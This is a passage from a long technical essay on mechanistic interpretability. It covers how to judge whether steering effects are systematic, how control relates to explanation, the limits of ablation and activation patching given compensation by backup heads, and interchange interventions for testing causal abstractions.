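Distance matching detects the circular mapping but misses the V-shaped one, in which the two most distant settings have the same output. The usual significance test for a correlation would be misleading here because the 28 pairs aren't independent: each setting appears in seven of them. A researcher can instead shuffle the outputs many times and count how often a shuffle produces an equally good match.

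The experimenter has to supply a measure of distance between settings and, more importantly, one between outputs. As with orderings, she can't derive the output distance from the settings distance, because the two would then match perfectly by definition. To measure politeness, for example, raters could score each text without knowing the steering strength.

When the output is a set of probabilities, one option is the Hellinger distance, which Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, use to compare a language model's answers:

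d(p, q) = (1/√2) √(Σ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²)

The Hellinger distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. In the toy model, the distances between the output distributions at successive steering strengths are 0.23, 0.34 and 0.23. The effect therefore looks less even than when measured by the logit difference, but more even than when measured by the probability of "Paris". Researchers should choose a measure before looking at the results.

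The two distances can also depend on each other in less obvious ways. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted one curve through a model's activations for the days of the week and another through its answers, and found that distances along the two curves matched closely. But they used the known order of the days to fit both. Going from Monday to Thursday means passing Tuesday and Wednesday on either curve, so some of the match comes from how the curves were fitted. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) describes a method that learns the activation curve without labels but keeps the same output curve.

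A match among known points also doesn't show how the output changes between them. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved an early-layer activation in equal steps around such a weekday curve and found that the output changed little near each day and rapidly between days.

### Predicting untried settings

The most direct test of whether an effect is systematic is to predict the outputs for untried settings. The researcher fits a rule to some of the settings, uses it to predict the outputs for the rest, and compares the rule's errors with those of a cruder guess, such as the average of the outputs already seen.

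Suppose she has tried only the odd-numbered settings. In the ordered mapping, a straight line through their outputs predicts the outputs of the even-numbered settings exactly. In the shuffled mapping, the odd settings give 4, 1, 3 and 2, and the best-fitting line predicts 2.9, 2.5, 2.1 and 1.7 for the even settings, whose real outputs are 7, 6, 8 and 5. The line misses by 4.2 on average, slightly worse than guessing 2.5, the average of the first four outputs, every time.

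The V-shaped mapping passes this test if the researcher tries the right kind of rule. A rule of the form a + b|s − c|, fitted to settings 1, 3, 6 and 8, predicts the other four exactly, but a straight line fitted to the same settings predicts 3 for each of those four. A failed prediction is therefore evidence only against the kind of rule she tried. The rule must also be simple compared with the data. A polynomial with eight adjustable coefficients can pass through any eight points, including the shuffled ones, so a perfect fit would not help her predict a ninth.

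She must also choose which settings to hold out. Predicting the output at strength 2.5 from results at 2 and 3 is usually easier than predicting it at 10 from results between 0 and 4, and a rule that succeeds at the first may still fail at the second. To measure how large an error is, she again needs an independent measure of the outputs. If the outputs are unordered categories, like the bases in DNA, she can count correct predictions instead. If the same setting gives different outputs on different runs, even the right rule will make some errors, so she has to repeat settings to find out how much of the error is noise.

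The shuffled mapping also happens to follow a rule. The outputs at settings 1 and 8 add up to 9, as do those at 2 and 7, 3 and 6, and 4 and 5. Someone who knew this in advance could try the first four settings and predict the last four outputs exactly. Only 1 in 105 possible shuffles has this property, but someone who noticed it only after seeing all eight outputs could have noticed many other patterns instead. If the component also accepts values between the eight settings, a fair test would be to predict that the outputs at 2.5 and 6.5 add up to 9, and then measure them.

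## What systematic effects add to control and to explanation

When a component has a systematic effect, researchers can predict the outputs of settings they haven't tried, so they can use the component to produce outputs that nobody has seen it produce. A systematic effect may also help with explanation, since a rule that links settings to outputs seems to explain each output better than a list of past results does. The case for control is stronger than the case for explanation, and a component can be excellent for control without helping anyone understand the network.

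### The argument from control

To control an output, an operator has to find a setting that produces it. If the effect is systematic, she can work out from a few trials roughly where to look, instead of trying settings until one works.

Ordering the stations on a dial saves a listener more trials when the dial has more positions. Suppose a dial has 1,000 positions, each with its own station, and she wants one frequency. If the stations are in order of frequency, she can start in the middle, check whether the frequency is too high or too low, and halve the range each time. This takes at most ten trials. If the stations are shuffled, she has to try positions until she finds the right one, which takes about 500 trials on average.

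Order also makes feedback possible. In the toy model, the logit difference between "Paris" and "Berlin" was 3 − 2α, so an operator who wanted a difference of −1 needed a steering strength of 2. On another prompt the difference might be 5 − 2α, and a strength of 2 would give 1. She can still reach −1 without knowing either formula, as long as more steering always lowers the difference. She measures the difference, raises α if it is too high or lowers α if it is too low, and repeats this until she reaches α = 3. On a shuffled dial, she couldn't tell which way to turn from the fact that the frequency was too low.

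Small slips also do less harm when nearby settings have similar outputs. On the six-position dial with its stations in order, a listener who misses her position by one is always 4 MHz off, compared with an average of 12 MHz on the shuffled dial. Putting the stations in order isn't always enough to keep these errors small. If the frequency rose by 1 MHz at most steps and by 80 MHz at one, the dial would still be in order, but a slip at the large step would put her 80 MHz off.

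When only a few outputs matter, a list of which setting produces which output is good enough. Someone who wants a model either to refuse a request or to answer it needs a list of just two settings. But she has to check the list again whenever the prompt changes.

### Control needs more than order

Lack of sleep makes people more likely to catch flu, yet doctors say the cause of flu is a virus. Ross argues in *Causal Control* that doctors single out causes that give specific, probable and stable control over a disease. By "specific" she means that the same cause lies behind all or most cases, so acting on it affects nearly all of them, whereas Woodward uses the word for fine-grained influence. Parkinson's disease seems to have no such cause, because different combinations of factors produce different cases. A language model might likewise refuse requests by several internal routes. Intervening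 on a component in one route could then have systematic effects and still leave most refusals unchanged.

Ross illustrates probable control with two light switches. Each position of the first switch produces the intended state of the light 99% of the time, and each position of the second only 60%. Moving either switch up makes the light more likely to be on. But if someone uses both positions equally often, the first switch has a specificity of 0.92 bits and the second only 0.03. A steering vector could resemble the second switch. The average politeness of a thousand replies might rise smoothly with steering strength even though the politeness of any single reply remained hard to predict.

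Control should also be stable, meaning that it holds across different circumstances. Vitamin C would be a poor target for preventing scurvy if it worked only for brown-haired people in Florida. Ross counts only the circumstances in which people want control, so it doesn't matter that the relation between vitamin C and scurvy fails where there is too little oxygen to survive. By the same standard, a steering vector needs to work only on the prompts that people send.

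Depriving a patient of oxygen ends a disease, in a sense, by killing the patient. Ross excludes such cases by requiring a cause to make the difference between having and not having the disease in living patients. Steering needs the same restriction. A vector that reduces a model's output to gibberish also removes rudeness, so a vector should count as controlling rudeness only if the output stays coherent.

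Ross's outcomes are usually binary, such as whether a patient has a disease. She treats influence over the disease's severity as a bonus, so for her it is enough to reliably switch the outcome on or off. Someone who wants to adjust politeness by degrees needs effects that are both ordered and reliable.

### The argument from explanation

On the interventionist view, explaining an event means citing its causes, which is useful because it helps people answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different, called w-questions. As Franklin-Hall explains, early versions of the view ranked explanations by how many w-questions they answer. Suppose someone asks why a radio is playing the station at 96 MHz. If the stations are in order, we can say that the dial is at position 3 and that the frequency is 84 + 4p, where p is the dial position. The listener can then work out what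 would have played at any other position. If the stations are shuffled, knowing that the dial is at position 4 doesn't let her do this, and she also needs the results for the other positions.

This argument has a gap, because someone with the complete list for the shuffled dial can answer every question about its six positions, just as someone with the formula can for the ordinary dial. If explanations are judged only by how many w-questions they answer, these two are equally good.

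One way to break the tie is to require explanations to be concise. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) connect understanding with compression. On their account, we understand a set of observations when we have a shorter description from which we could reproduce them or predict new ones. If the stations are evenly spaced and in order, two numbers are enough to describe them, however many positions the dial has. Specifying one particular shuffle of 1,000 stations takes about 8,500 bits. They add that compression isn't sufficient, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

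The tie also disappears when a component can take any value in a range, as most parts of a network can. No list can cover every setting, so someone who has only a list can't answer questions about the values in between. The argument from explanation is therefore strongest for continuous settings.

Even there, the rule explains only how the output depends on the setting. Franklin-Hall compares two explanations of a car's acceleration. The first includes only how far the driver pressed the pedal, and the second adds the states of the engine's parts and how they connect. With the second, we can answer every question that we can with the first, and also questions about what would happen if a part failed. A rule that links steering strength to politeness is like the first explanation, because it leaves out the parts in between.

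### Franklin-Hall's objection

If more detail always answers more questions, it is hard to see why anyone should explain a model's behaviour by one direction in activation space rather than by thousands of separate activations. Woodward's main answer is proportionality, the requirement that an explanation leave out needless detail. Franklin-Hall tests this answer with the example of a pigeon that pecks at targets of any shade of red. When the pigeon pecks at a scarlet target, most people think the target's being red explains the peck better than its being scarlet.

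She argues that proportionality doesn't support that preference, because we are free to choose the alternatives. If the cause can be either scarlet or cyan, switching between them always changes whether the pigeon pecks, so the pair scarlet/cyan is exactly as proportionate as the pair red/not red.

We could also require the cause to cover every way of getting the pigeon to peck, which rules out scarlet/cyan but makes the explanation too broad. The pigeon would peck if someone fed it, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its cerebellum, so the best explanation would be that it experienced a red target or food or tickling or stimulation. We would learn very little from this about what happened. Preferring stable causes doesn't help either, because we can write the background conditions each item depends on, such as enough light to see the target, into the description. The causal relationship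 then holds whatever the background. Interventionists accept any variable with at least two values, so they have no grounds for rejecting this disjunctive one.

Requiring systematicity makes no difference in the pigeon example, because with only two outcomes every one-to-one mapping runs in order, either up or down. The requirement matters more when the effect has degrees. If the pigeon pecked faster at longer wavelengths, wavelength would have a systematic effect on the rate of pecking, while "red or food or tickling" would not, because its values have no order of their own. Someone could rank them by how much pecking each one causes, but that would be like renaming the stations on a shuffled dial.

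Systematicity excludes some artificial variables, but only if we already accept that some orderings are legitimate and others aren't, and interventionism doesn't determine which are legitimate. Systematicity is a reason to prefer orderly variables to disorderly ones at any level, but not to prefer high-level variables as such. In the toy model, the logit difference varies as systematically with the first entry of the running vector as it does with the steering strength.

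Franklin-Hall also criticises Campbell's control variables, which she takes to be variables that people can currently manipulate. The right explanation would then depend on the technology of the day, and astrophysicists would have trouble explaining anything. This is a good objection to that version of the idea, but it has little force if a control variable is a cause with systematic effects, because a cause can have systematic effects whether or not anyone can manipulate it.

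Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies that interventionists do have a reason to prefer moderately abstract explanations, which serve their aims best by balancing specificity and generality. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is one correct level of abstraction. They recommend judging a way of dividing a network into parts by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention in a given research context. By that standard, if a direction has a systematic effect on an output, someone who wants to control that output has good reason to describe the network in terms of that direction, though someone who wants to know how the network computes the output may need different parts.

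### Control without explanation

One participant in a user study controlled a model's prediction without understanding why it was wrong. In *From Attribution to Action* (2026), participants tried to correct a prediction after a typographic attack, in which writing in a picture misleads a model about what the picture shows. This participant neither recognised the problem nor identified the responsible component, but fixed the prediction on the fourth attempt by steering components and watching what happened.

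A vector can also steer outputs systematically without being the direction that the network uses. Suppose the toy model's running vector had a third entry that the final matrix ignored. Adding any multiple of (−1, 1, 0) would then give the same outputs as adding the same multiple of (−1, 1, 5), so no test of the outputs could show which vector, if either, resembled what the model does without intervention.

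*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) generalises this point. When the strength α is low, steering with a vector v changes the logits by approximately αJv, where the matrix J gives the sensitivity of each logit to each entry of the activation. If Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so adding v₀ to v makes no difference. In two language models and for five traits, including politeness and formality, adding a random direction at right angles to v had a negligible effect on the average trait score, and the scores with and without it stayed close at strengths from 0 to 3.

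The algebra is more convincing than the experiment. A random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions will often have little effect, whatever effect v has. In one case, two methods of extracting a "sentiment" vector produced vectors pointing in partly opposite directions, yet the steered texts had similar scores. That could also happen if neither vector changed the sentiment much. And because J depends on the prompt, a direction that has no effect on one prompt may have some effect on another. Still, the argument shows that even a perfect dose–response curve, a plot of output against steering strength, can't identify one direction as the one the network uses. This doesn't matter for control, since any of the equivalent vectors will work.

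Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared steering with a model's natural activations. They tested a Qwen model on turning verbs into the past tense and a Llama model on translating English into Spanish. They gave each model ten examples with the answers mixed up, so that "dog" might be paired with "gato". They then steered the model by adding, at one layer, a vector averaged from attention heads on prompts with correct examples. As a reference, they copied the last token's activations from the correct prompt at that layer and every later one. Steering achieved 54% of the reference effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama.

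But the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the activations on correct and mixed-up prompts. When Shih and colleagues shrank them to that typical length, the effect fell below 2% of the reference. Copying the correct activation at that layer did no better. In Qwen, three other vectors of the same length, including one for a different task, worked at least as well as the past-tense vector. The steering therefore didn't work by recreating the model's usual activation at that layer. Shih and colleagues tested one task and one layer in each model, chosen because steering worked well there. The models might still represent the tasks at other layers or across several activations.

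They also describe an intervention that does support an explanation. They trained a language model to track a state through a series of moves, writing it down after each one. Part of the state was a bit (0 or 1) that depended on the order of the moves. They flipped this bit in the model's activations without changing the written text. If the model computed with the flipped bit, it should apply the next move to the altered state. It did so 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the answer changed to match.

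The bit has only two values, so its effect has no order to preserve. The evidence comes from a known rule that predicts a different result for each combination of the bit and the next move. Ordinary steering rarely comes with such a rule. Barez and colleagues therefore treat successful steering as evidence that a direction influences behaviour, but not as an explanation of how, because the vector may affect several features at once or work through an unintended pathway.

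### Explanation without control

A mechanism can also be simple and completely known but too sensitive to control. One example is the rule that repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Small errors roughly double at each step on average, so an error of one part in ten billion can grow to the size of the whole range in about 33 steps. If a physical system worked this way, we could explain any outcome from the starting point, but we couldn't set that point accurately enough to choose the outcome.

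Researchers can set a network's activations precisely and rerun it as often as they like. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers know a network's arithmetic completely and can intervene on it anywhere, but that it isn't obvious how to use this to predict and control the network's behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't regard this low-level knowledge as understanding, so it isn't a clear case of explanation without control. A clearer case would be a mechanism that researchers understood but whose useful settings varied so much from prompt to prompt that no one could choose them in advance.

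Such cases are compatible with interventionism. Ross notes that doctors cite gene variants as causes of disease even though they can't alter those genes in patients. They mean that the patient's condition would be different if the genes were altered. Explanation in this sense requires only that an intervention would make a difference, while control also requires that someone can carry it out and choose the result.

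### Judging methods by intervention

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging interpretability methods by how well they let people change a model's behaviour. If a method labels part of an activation "references to Paris", increasing that part should make the model mention Paris more often.

They compared several ways of turning activations into features that people can read. The logit lens multiplies an intermediate activation by the model's final matrix, as if no layers remained, so each feature is a token. The tuned lens does the same after a learned correction. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that describes each activation using a few features from a learned dictionary of thousands. People or language models then label the features. For these methods, the experimenters converted an activation into features, increased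 one feature and converted the result back into an activation. They also steered along the directions found by probes, used ordinary steering vectors and, as a baseline, prompted the model to talk about the topic.

The test used four models, ten topics (such as chess, coffee and yoga) and 210 open-ended prompts (such as "What is your favorite dad joke?"). An intervention succeeded if the topic's word or phrase appeared in the next 30 tokens. A language model rated the coherence of the text, and the correlation between its ratings and human ratings ranged from 0.71 to 0.94, depending on the model.

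Success rose with the size of the edit and then levelled off, and very large edits produced endless repetition. The two lenses generally did best, with success rates of about 0.5 and 0.6 at near-normal coherence. Probes did worse, although they identified every topic with 100% accuracy. Inaccurate labels limited the autoencoders. For example, a feature labelled "coffee" sometimes responded to beans. Prompting worked better than all of these methods on the three models that could follow instructions. It was also generally better on the harder tasks of producing religious language, gendered language and French.

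Prompting ranks first but explains nothing about a model's internal computation, so this is a poor ranking of explanations. The logit lens also had an advantage unrelated to understanding, because it pushes the activation towards the token "coffee" and the test counts whether "coffee" appears. The lenses and the autoencoders changed activations in nearly perpendicular directions even when both succeeded, so success doesn't show how the model represents coffee. Failure is more informative, because if increasing a "coffee" feature by many different amounts never makes the model mention coffee, the label is probably wrong.

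Other researchers had already questioned what successful edits show. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that a successful edit doesn't establish that the edited component is necessary for the behaviour, or even the best one to edit. Wang and Veitch (2025) give an example in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, using a model with 1,024 attention heads and 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. Following earlier work, they picked the 16 heads from which probes could best tell true answers from false ones. Adding a "truthful" direction at these heads made the answers more truthful and informative than doing the same at 16 random heads, which seems to show that the chosen heads are special.

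Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best edit for each set of heads. The random heads now worked about as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to the result of training the attention layers throughout the model. Of 24 single heads that they picked at random, five worked just as well on their own, and none of those five had high probe accuracy.

A trained edit may add truthfulness to the model instead of using anything the head already represents, so its success at random heads doesn't prove that the chosen heads are no different from the others. Simpler edits did distinguish the chosen heads from random ones, but researchers had used the same activations to choose the heads and construct those edits, which could explain the difference. A more convincing test would use edits no larger than the network's natural changes and check predictions that depend on the proposed mechanism,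 as Shih and colleagues did when they changed the move that followed the flipped bit.

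## Removing or replacing a component once

Most experiments on network components compare a component's natural activation with only one replacement. This comparison can show whether the component affects the output, but not whether the effect is systematic. It can also give a badly wrong estimate of how much the component contributes, because networks often compensate for damage.

### How a single comparison works

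In a much-studied task called indirect object identification (IOI), models complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary". To test whether one of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model, matters for this task, a researcher runs the prompt and records the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". She then runs it again with the head's output set to zero or to an average, and subtracts the new logit difference from the old one. She repeats this on many prompts and averages the results.

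A patch takes three runs. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the example of "The manager", which calls for "is", and "The managers", which calls for "are". The researcher stores the component's activation on "The managers", then runs "The manager" once normally and once with that activation in place. Let Y(x, m) be the logit difference between "is" and "are" when the prompt is x and the component's activation is m, and let M(x) be its natural activation on x. If x is "The manager" and x′ is "The managers", the component's indirect effect is

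IE = Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x′))

If the logit difference is 2 in the normal run and 0.5 in the patched run, the indirect effect is 1.5.

Researchers call this noising, because it puts an activation from the altered prompt into a run on the original one. Denoising puts an activation from the original prompt into a run on the altered one. If the logit difference on "The managers" is −2, and patching in the activation from "The manager" raises it to −1.2, the denoising effect is 0.8. The two effects can differ because the rest of the network is processing a different prompt in each case.

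### Two settings give two points

Suppose a listener tries only positions 1 and 2 on the six-position dials described earlier. She gets 88 and 92 MHz on the ordinary dial, and 100 and 88 MHz on the shuffled one. She can draw a straight line through either pair. For position 3, the first line correctly predicts 96 MHz, but the second predicts 76 MHz when the real frequency is 108 MHz. She could not have known from positions 1 and 2 alone which line would predict correctly.

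Ablation and patching have the same limitation as the pigeon example. They compare the output at a component's natural activation with the output at its replacement, but the outputs in between could follow a straight line, a sudden step, a wave or no pattern at all. Two different outputs always fall in some order, so an experiment with two settings can never find disorder. However large the effect is, it shows only that the component is relevant.

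Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, add that experimenters often don't know which point they have tested. They studied how language models judge statements true or false, using pairs of statements that differ in one detail. Their scale places a neuron at 1 when it has its natural activation, at −1 when it has its activation from the partner statement, and at 0 halfway between. If the natural activation is 2 and the partner's is −2, setting the neuron to zero puts it halfway. If they are 5 and 1, zero is at −1.5, beyond the partner's value, and if they are 3 and 2, it is at −5. The same ablation therefore removes the difference between true and false for one pair and more than reverses it for another, and an average over many pairs mixes these cases.

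### When other components compensate

The size of an effect can also be a poor guide to what a component does. Suppose one head adds 3 to a logit difference and the rest of the model adds 1. A backup head adds nothing while the first head is active, but adds 2.4 when the first head is silenced. Silencing the first head then lowers the logit difference by only 0.6, from 4 to 3.4, even though that head was adding 3.

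| Main head | Backup head | Logit difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 1 + 3 + 0 = 4 | 0 |
| Silenced | Active | 1 + 0 + 2.4 = 3.4 | 0.6 |
| Active | Silenced | 1 + 3 + 0 = 4 | 0 |
| Silenced | Silenced | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | 3 |

Ablating the main head has an effect of 0.6, a fifth of what the head contributes. Ablating the backup head has no effect, so it looks the same as a head that has nothing to do with the task.

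In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind found compensation of this kind in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that test factual knowledge, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one layer at a time, replacing its output at the last token with outputs recorded on 15 other prompts. They compared each layer's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the top answer's logit if nothing else changes, with the total effect of ablating it. The total effect was smaller for most prompts and layers, though it should be at least as large, since an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

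In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logits. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and that some researchers had suspected was the cause.

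GPT-2 small contains an example much like the one in the table. Three heads called name movers copy the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three lowers the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads raise their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest.

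Compensation also makes effects hard to compare across models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) worked out the effect of an ablation that removes 0.5 logits of direct contribution to the IOI task from models in the Pythia family. The logit difference rose by about 0.05 in the smallest model (410 million parameters) and fell by about 0.38 in the largest (12 billion). Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that the ablated heads didn't matter in the small model.

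Part of the explanation is that some heads suppress whichever name the model is about to output. These heads lowered the logit difference by about 1.1 in the small model and 0.2 in the large one, so weakening their suppression could raise it more in the small model. The large model still compensated somewhat. When Gupta and colleagues held the responding heads at their normal outputs, the damage grew by about 0.3 logits.

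Ahmad and colleagues argue that a network can appear to repair itself after an ablation without any backup component switching on. In the four models they studied, one or two neurons carried just over half of the true-or-false verdict, and other components opposed it even without any intervention. When they set the main neurons to intermediate values, 68 of 81 later components responded roughly in proportion. Of these, 52 opposed the verdict less as the main signal weakened. Ablating the main neurons therefore also reduces this opposition, which looks like repair.

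They think this explains self-repair in general, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one verdict task and the IOI task, where seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the pattern. But their results do show that compensation after an ablation is poor evidence of a switch.

### Interactions between components

Compensation is one kind of interaction, in which the effect of one component depends on the state of others. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that noising always includes such interactions:

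noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

interaction = Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x′)) + Y(x′, M(x′))

In the "manager" example, the interaction is 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7. It measures how much the component's effect changes when the rest of the network processes x instead of x′.

One name mover head in GPT-2 small has a denoising effect of 2.575 logits and an interaction of −2.281, which leaves a noising effect of 0.294. Of the model's 144 heads, it ranks first by denoising effect but twelfth by noising effect.

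Relying on denoising instead would miss other heads. Nine heads in the same model detect that a name has occurred twice or help pass this information on. Restoring one of them on a prompt with no repeated name does almost nothing, because there is no repetition to detect. All nine rank among the top 26 heads under noising, but only one does under denoising.

The two rankings agree much better when the prompts are similar. The rank correlation was 0.996 for GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differed by one word, and 0.15 for the larger GPT-2 medium on IOI, where the prompts differed more.

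Replacing one group of heads can also reverse the effect of another group. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 heads in the published IOI circuit, the set of heads thought to perform the task, and the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they replaced the outputs of all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The other 118 heads add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is intact, but subtract 1.08 when its outputs are replaced.

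Not every interaction is large. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, tested whether a name mover's effect stays the same when an earlier head changes. They used four runs:

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

Here u and v are replacement outputs for the earlier head and the name mover, and 0 means that a head keeps its normal output. If the two effects add, T is zero. In a typical case T was about 2.6% of the name mover's usual effect, although the largest values were around 17%.

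This result doesn't show whether the earlier head changes the name mover's output, since Kadu and colleagues fixed that output in every run. In the example with the backup head, their test would find no interaction because it holds the backup's response fixed.

### Redundant causes and broken chains

Philosophers studied similar problems long before ablation studies existed. Mueller discusses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock and also without Billy's, so testing them one at a time suggests that neither was a cause. This is called overdetermination. Similarly, two neurons in a network might each be enough to push a third close to its maximum, so ablating either one would change little.

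If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first, her throw preempts Billy's, which would have broken the bottle a moment later. Backup heads are like Billy's rock, and a researcher can find them only after removing the heads that preempt them. In 2024 Mueller noted that researchers had found preemption in large language models but not simultaneous overdetermination, where several causes act at once and each would have been enough alone. Several components often push an output the same way, but their contributions usually add up, so ablating any one of them has a measurable effect.

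Another problem is that causal dependence isn't always transitive. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. McGrath and colleagues describe a simple mathematical case in which an output y is x + f and a later component sets f to −x. Changing x changes f, and changing f by hand changes y, but if only x is changed by hand, f cancels the change and y stays at zero. So a researcher who has shown that A affects B and that B affects the output can't conclude that A affects the output.

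Keeping only the components that affect the output can leave out the steps that explain how an intermediate result arises. An earlier study of a small Pythia model had found a feature that helps to continue numbered lists, but no features that fed into it. Mueller measured effects on this feature instead of on the output, and found a chain from features that detect individual numbers, through features that detect lists of numbers, to features that detect increasing sequences. He recommends treating each link in such a chain as a local relationship, unless everything has to pass through the component in the middle.

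### Joint ablations and restoration tests

Single ablations and patches are still a good way to find candidates. Testing every head in GPT-2 small takes only 144 altered runs per prompt. A large noising effect also shows that the model's usual output requires the component's normal activation, at least on those prompts and with that replacement. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying reward models, lists noising as a test of necessity and denoising as a test of sufficiency. But a small noising effect doesn't show that a component is unused, and denoising tests sufficiency only with the rest of the network still running.

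Ablating and patching the same components guards against some mistakes. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) point out in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* that an ablation can remove a response merely by disrupting the model, while a patch can shift the output even if other components would have preserved the response without the patched one. They gave Pythia-410M prompts containing 200 letters, either 50 Bs and 150 Cs or the reverse, and measured how the mix changed its preference between two answer words. When the Bs came first, ablating one head removed 91% of this change, and patching that head between the two mixes reproduced the change with an average error of about 3%. When the Cs came first, ablating twelve heads removed only 66% of the change, and patching them reproduced it with an average error of 24%.

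To find backups, researchers have to ablate components together. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three, so trying every combination is impractical for larger sets. Gong and colleagues instead start from a set of heads already known to be important. They ablate each remaining head twice, once with the known set intact and once with it removed, and look for heads whose effect is larger when the set is removed. Starting from the three name movers, their method ranked a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they started from other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure was 40%, so the backups they found were specific to the name movers.

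They then tested whether these heads compensated for the removal. After removing the name movers, they held the eight top-ranked heads at their outputs from the intact model. This caused a further drop of 0.90 logits, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads. A head that changes after an ablation without compensating for it would fail this test, because preventing the change would make no difference. The method requires researchers to already know at least one of the main heads.

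The results of some joint ablations can also help predict others. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) built small networks with a known structure and trained a model to predict the effects of ablations it hadn't seen. Raising the number of pairs in its training data from 4 to 56 cut the average error from 0.0335 to 0.0148. The model identified redundant components well, but not components that work only in combination.

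Being able to predict the effects of untried combinations is useful, but it doesn't let a researcher predict the effects of untried settings. Someone who knew what happens when each possible set of heads is missing still couldn't work out from that what happens when one head is at half its usual strength.

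## Swapping internal values and checking a predicted answer

In an interchange intervention, a researcher predicts the effect of a patch before running it. She writes down an algorithm that the network might be following, including its intermediate results. She then replaces one of those results inside the network with the result from another input, and checks whether the network's answer matches the algorithm's answer after the same swap. By repeating this on many pairs of inputs, she tests the mapping from the intermediate result to the output at many points instead of two.

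### Adding three numbers

A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab explains the method with a small network that adds three numbers. The network has one hidden layer of three neurons, L1, L2 and L3. Suppose a researcher thinks that the network adds the first two numbers, holds their sum in L3, keeps the third number separately, and then adds it to the sum.

On the input [1, 3, 5], the sum of the first two numbers is 4 and the output is 9. On [4, 5, 6], that intermediate sum is 9 and the output is 15. If the 9 from the second calculation replaces the 4 in the first, the algorithm gives 9 + 5 = 14. To make the same swap in the network, a researcher runs it on [4, 5, 6], stores the value of L3, and then runs it on [1, 3, 5] with L3 set to the stored value. An output of 14 is evidence that L3 holds the intermediate sum.

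The evidence is better than a mere change in the output would be, because other hypotheses about L3 predict other numbers.

| What L3 holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 |
| The third number | 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 |
| The second number | 1 + 5 + 5 = 11 |
| The first number | 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 |
| The sum of the last two numbers | 1 + 11 = 12 |
| The sum of the first two numbers | 9 + 5 = 14 |
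| The sum of all three numbers | 15 |

An output of 12 would fit two of these hypotheses, so she would need another pair of inputs to choose between them. With [4, 5, 9] as the second input, the output would be 12 if L3 held the first number and 15 if it held the sum of the last two.

### Causal abstraction and its score

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, define what it means for such a hypothesis to be exactly right. An alignment pairs each variable in the algorithm with a part of the network, and includes a function τ that translates activations into values of the variables. The algorithm A is a causal abstraction of the network N under this alignment if, for every input x and every intervention i on the network,

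τ(N(x) under i) = A(τ(x)) under τ(i)

Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and then running the algorithm. In the sum example, putting a new value into L3 must have the same effect as writing down a new sum and finishing the addition by hand.

Trained networks rarely fit an algorithm this perfectly, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. If the network gives the predicted output after 940 of 1,000 swaps, its IIA is 94%. A network can add correctly on every ordinary input and still have a low IIA, because it may reach the right answers using a different algorithm. Researchers also need to compare the score with a baseline, since guessing gives about 50% when there are only two possible answers.

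### Learning where to swap

The variable may not be in any single neuron. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes "p and q", where 1 means true and 0 means false. Its two neurons have the values

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q
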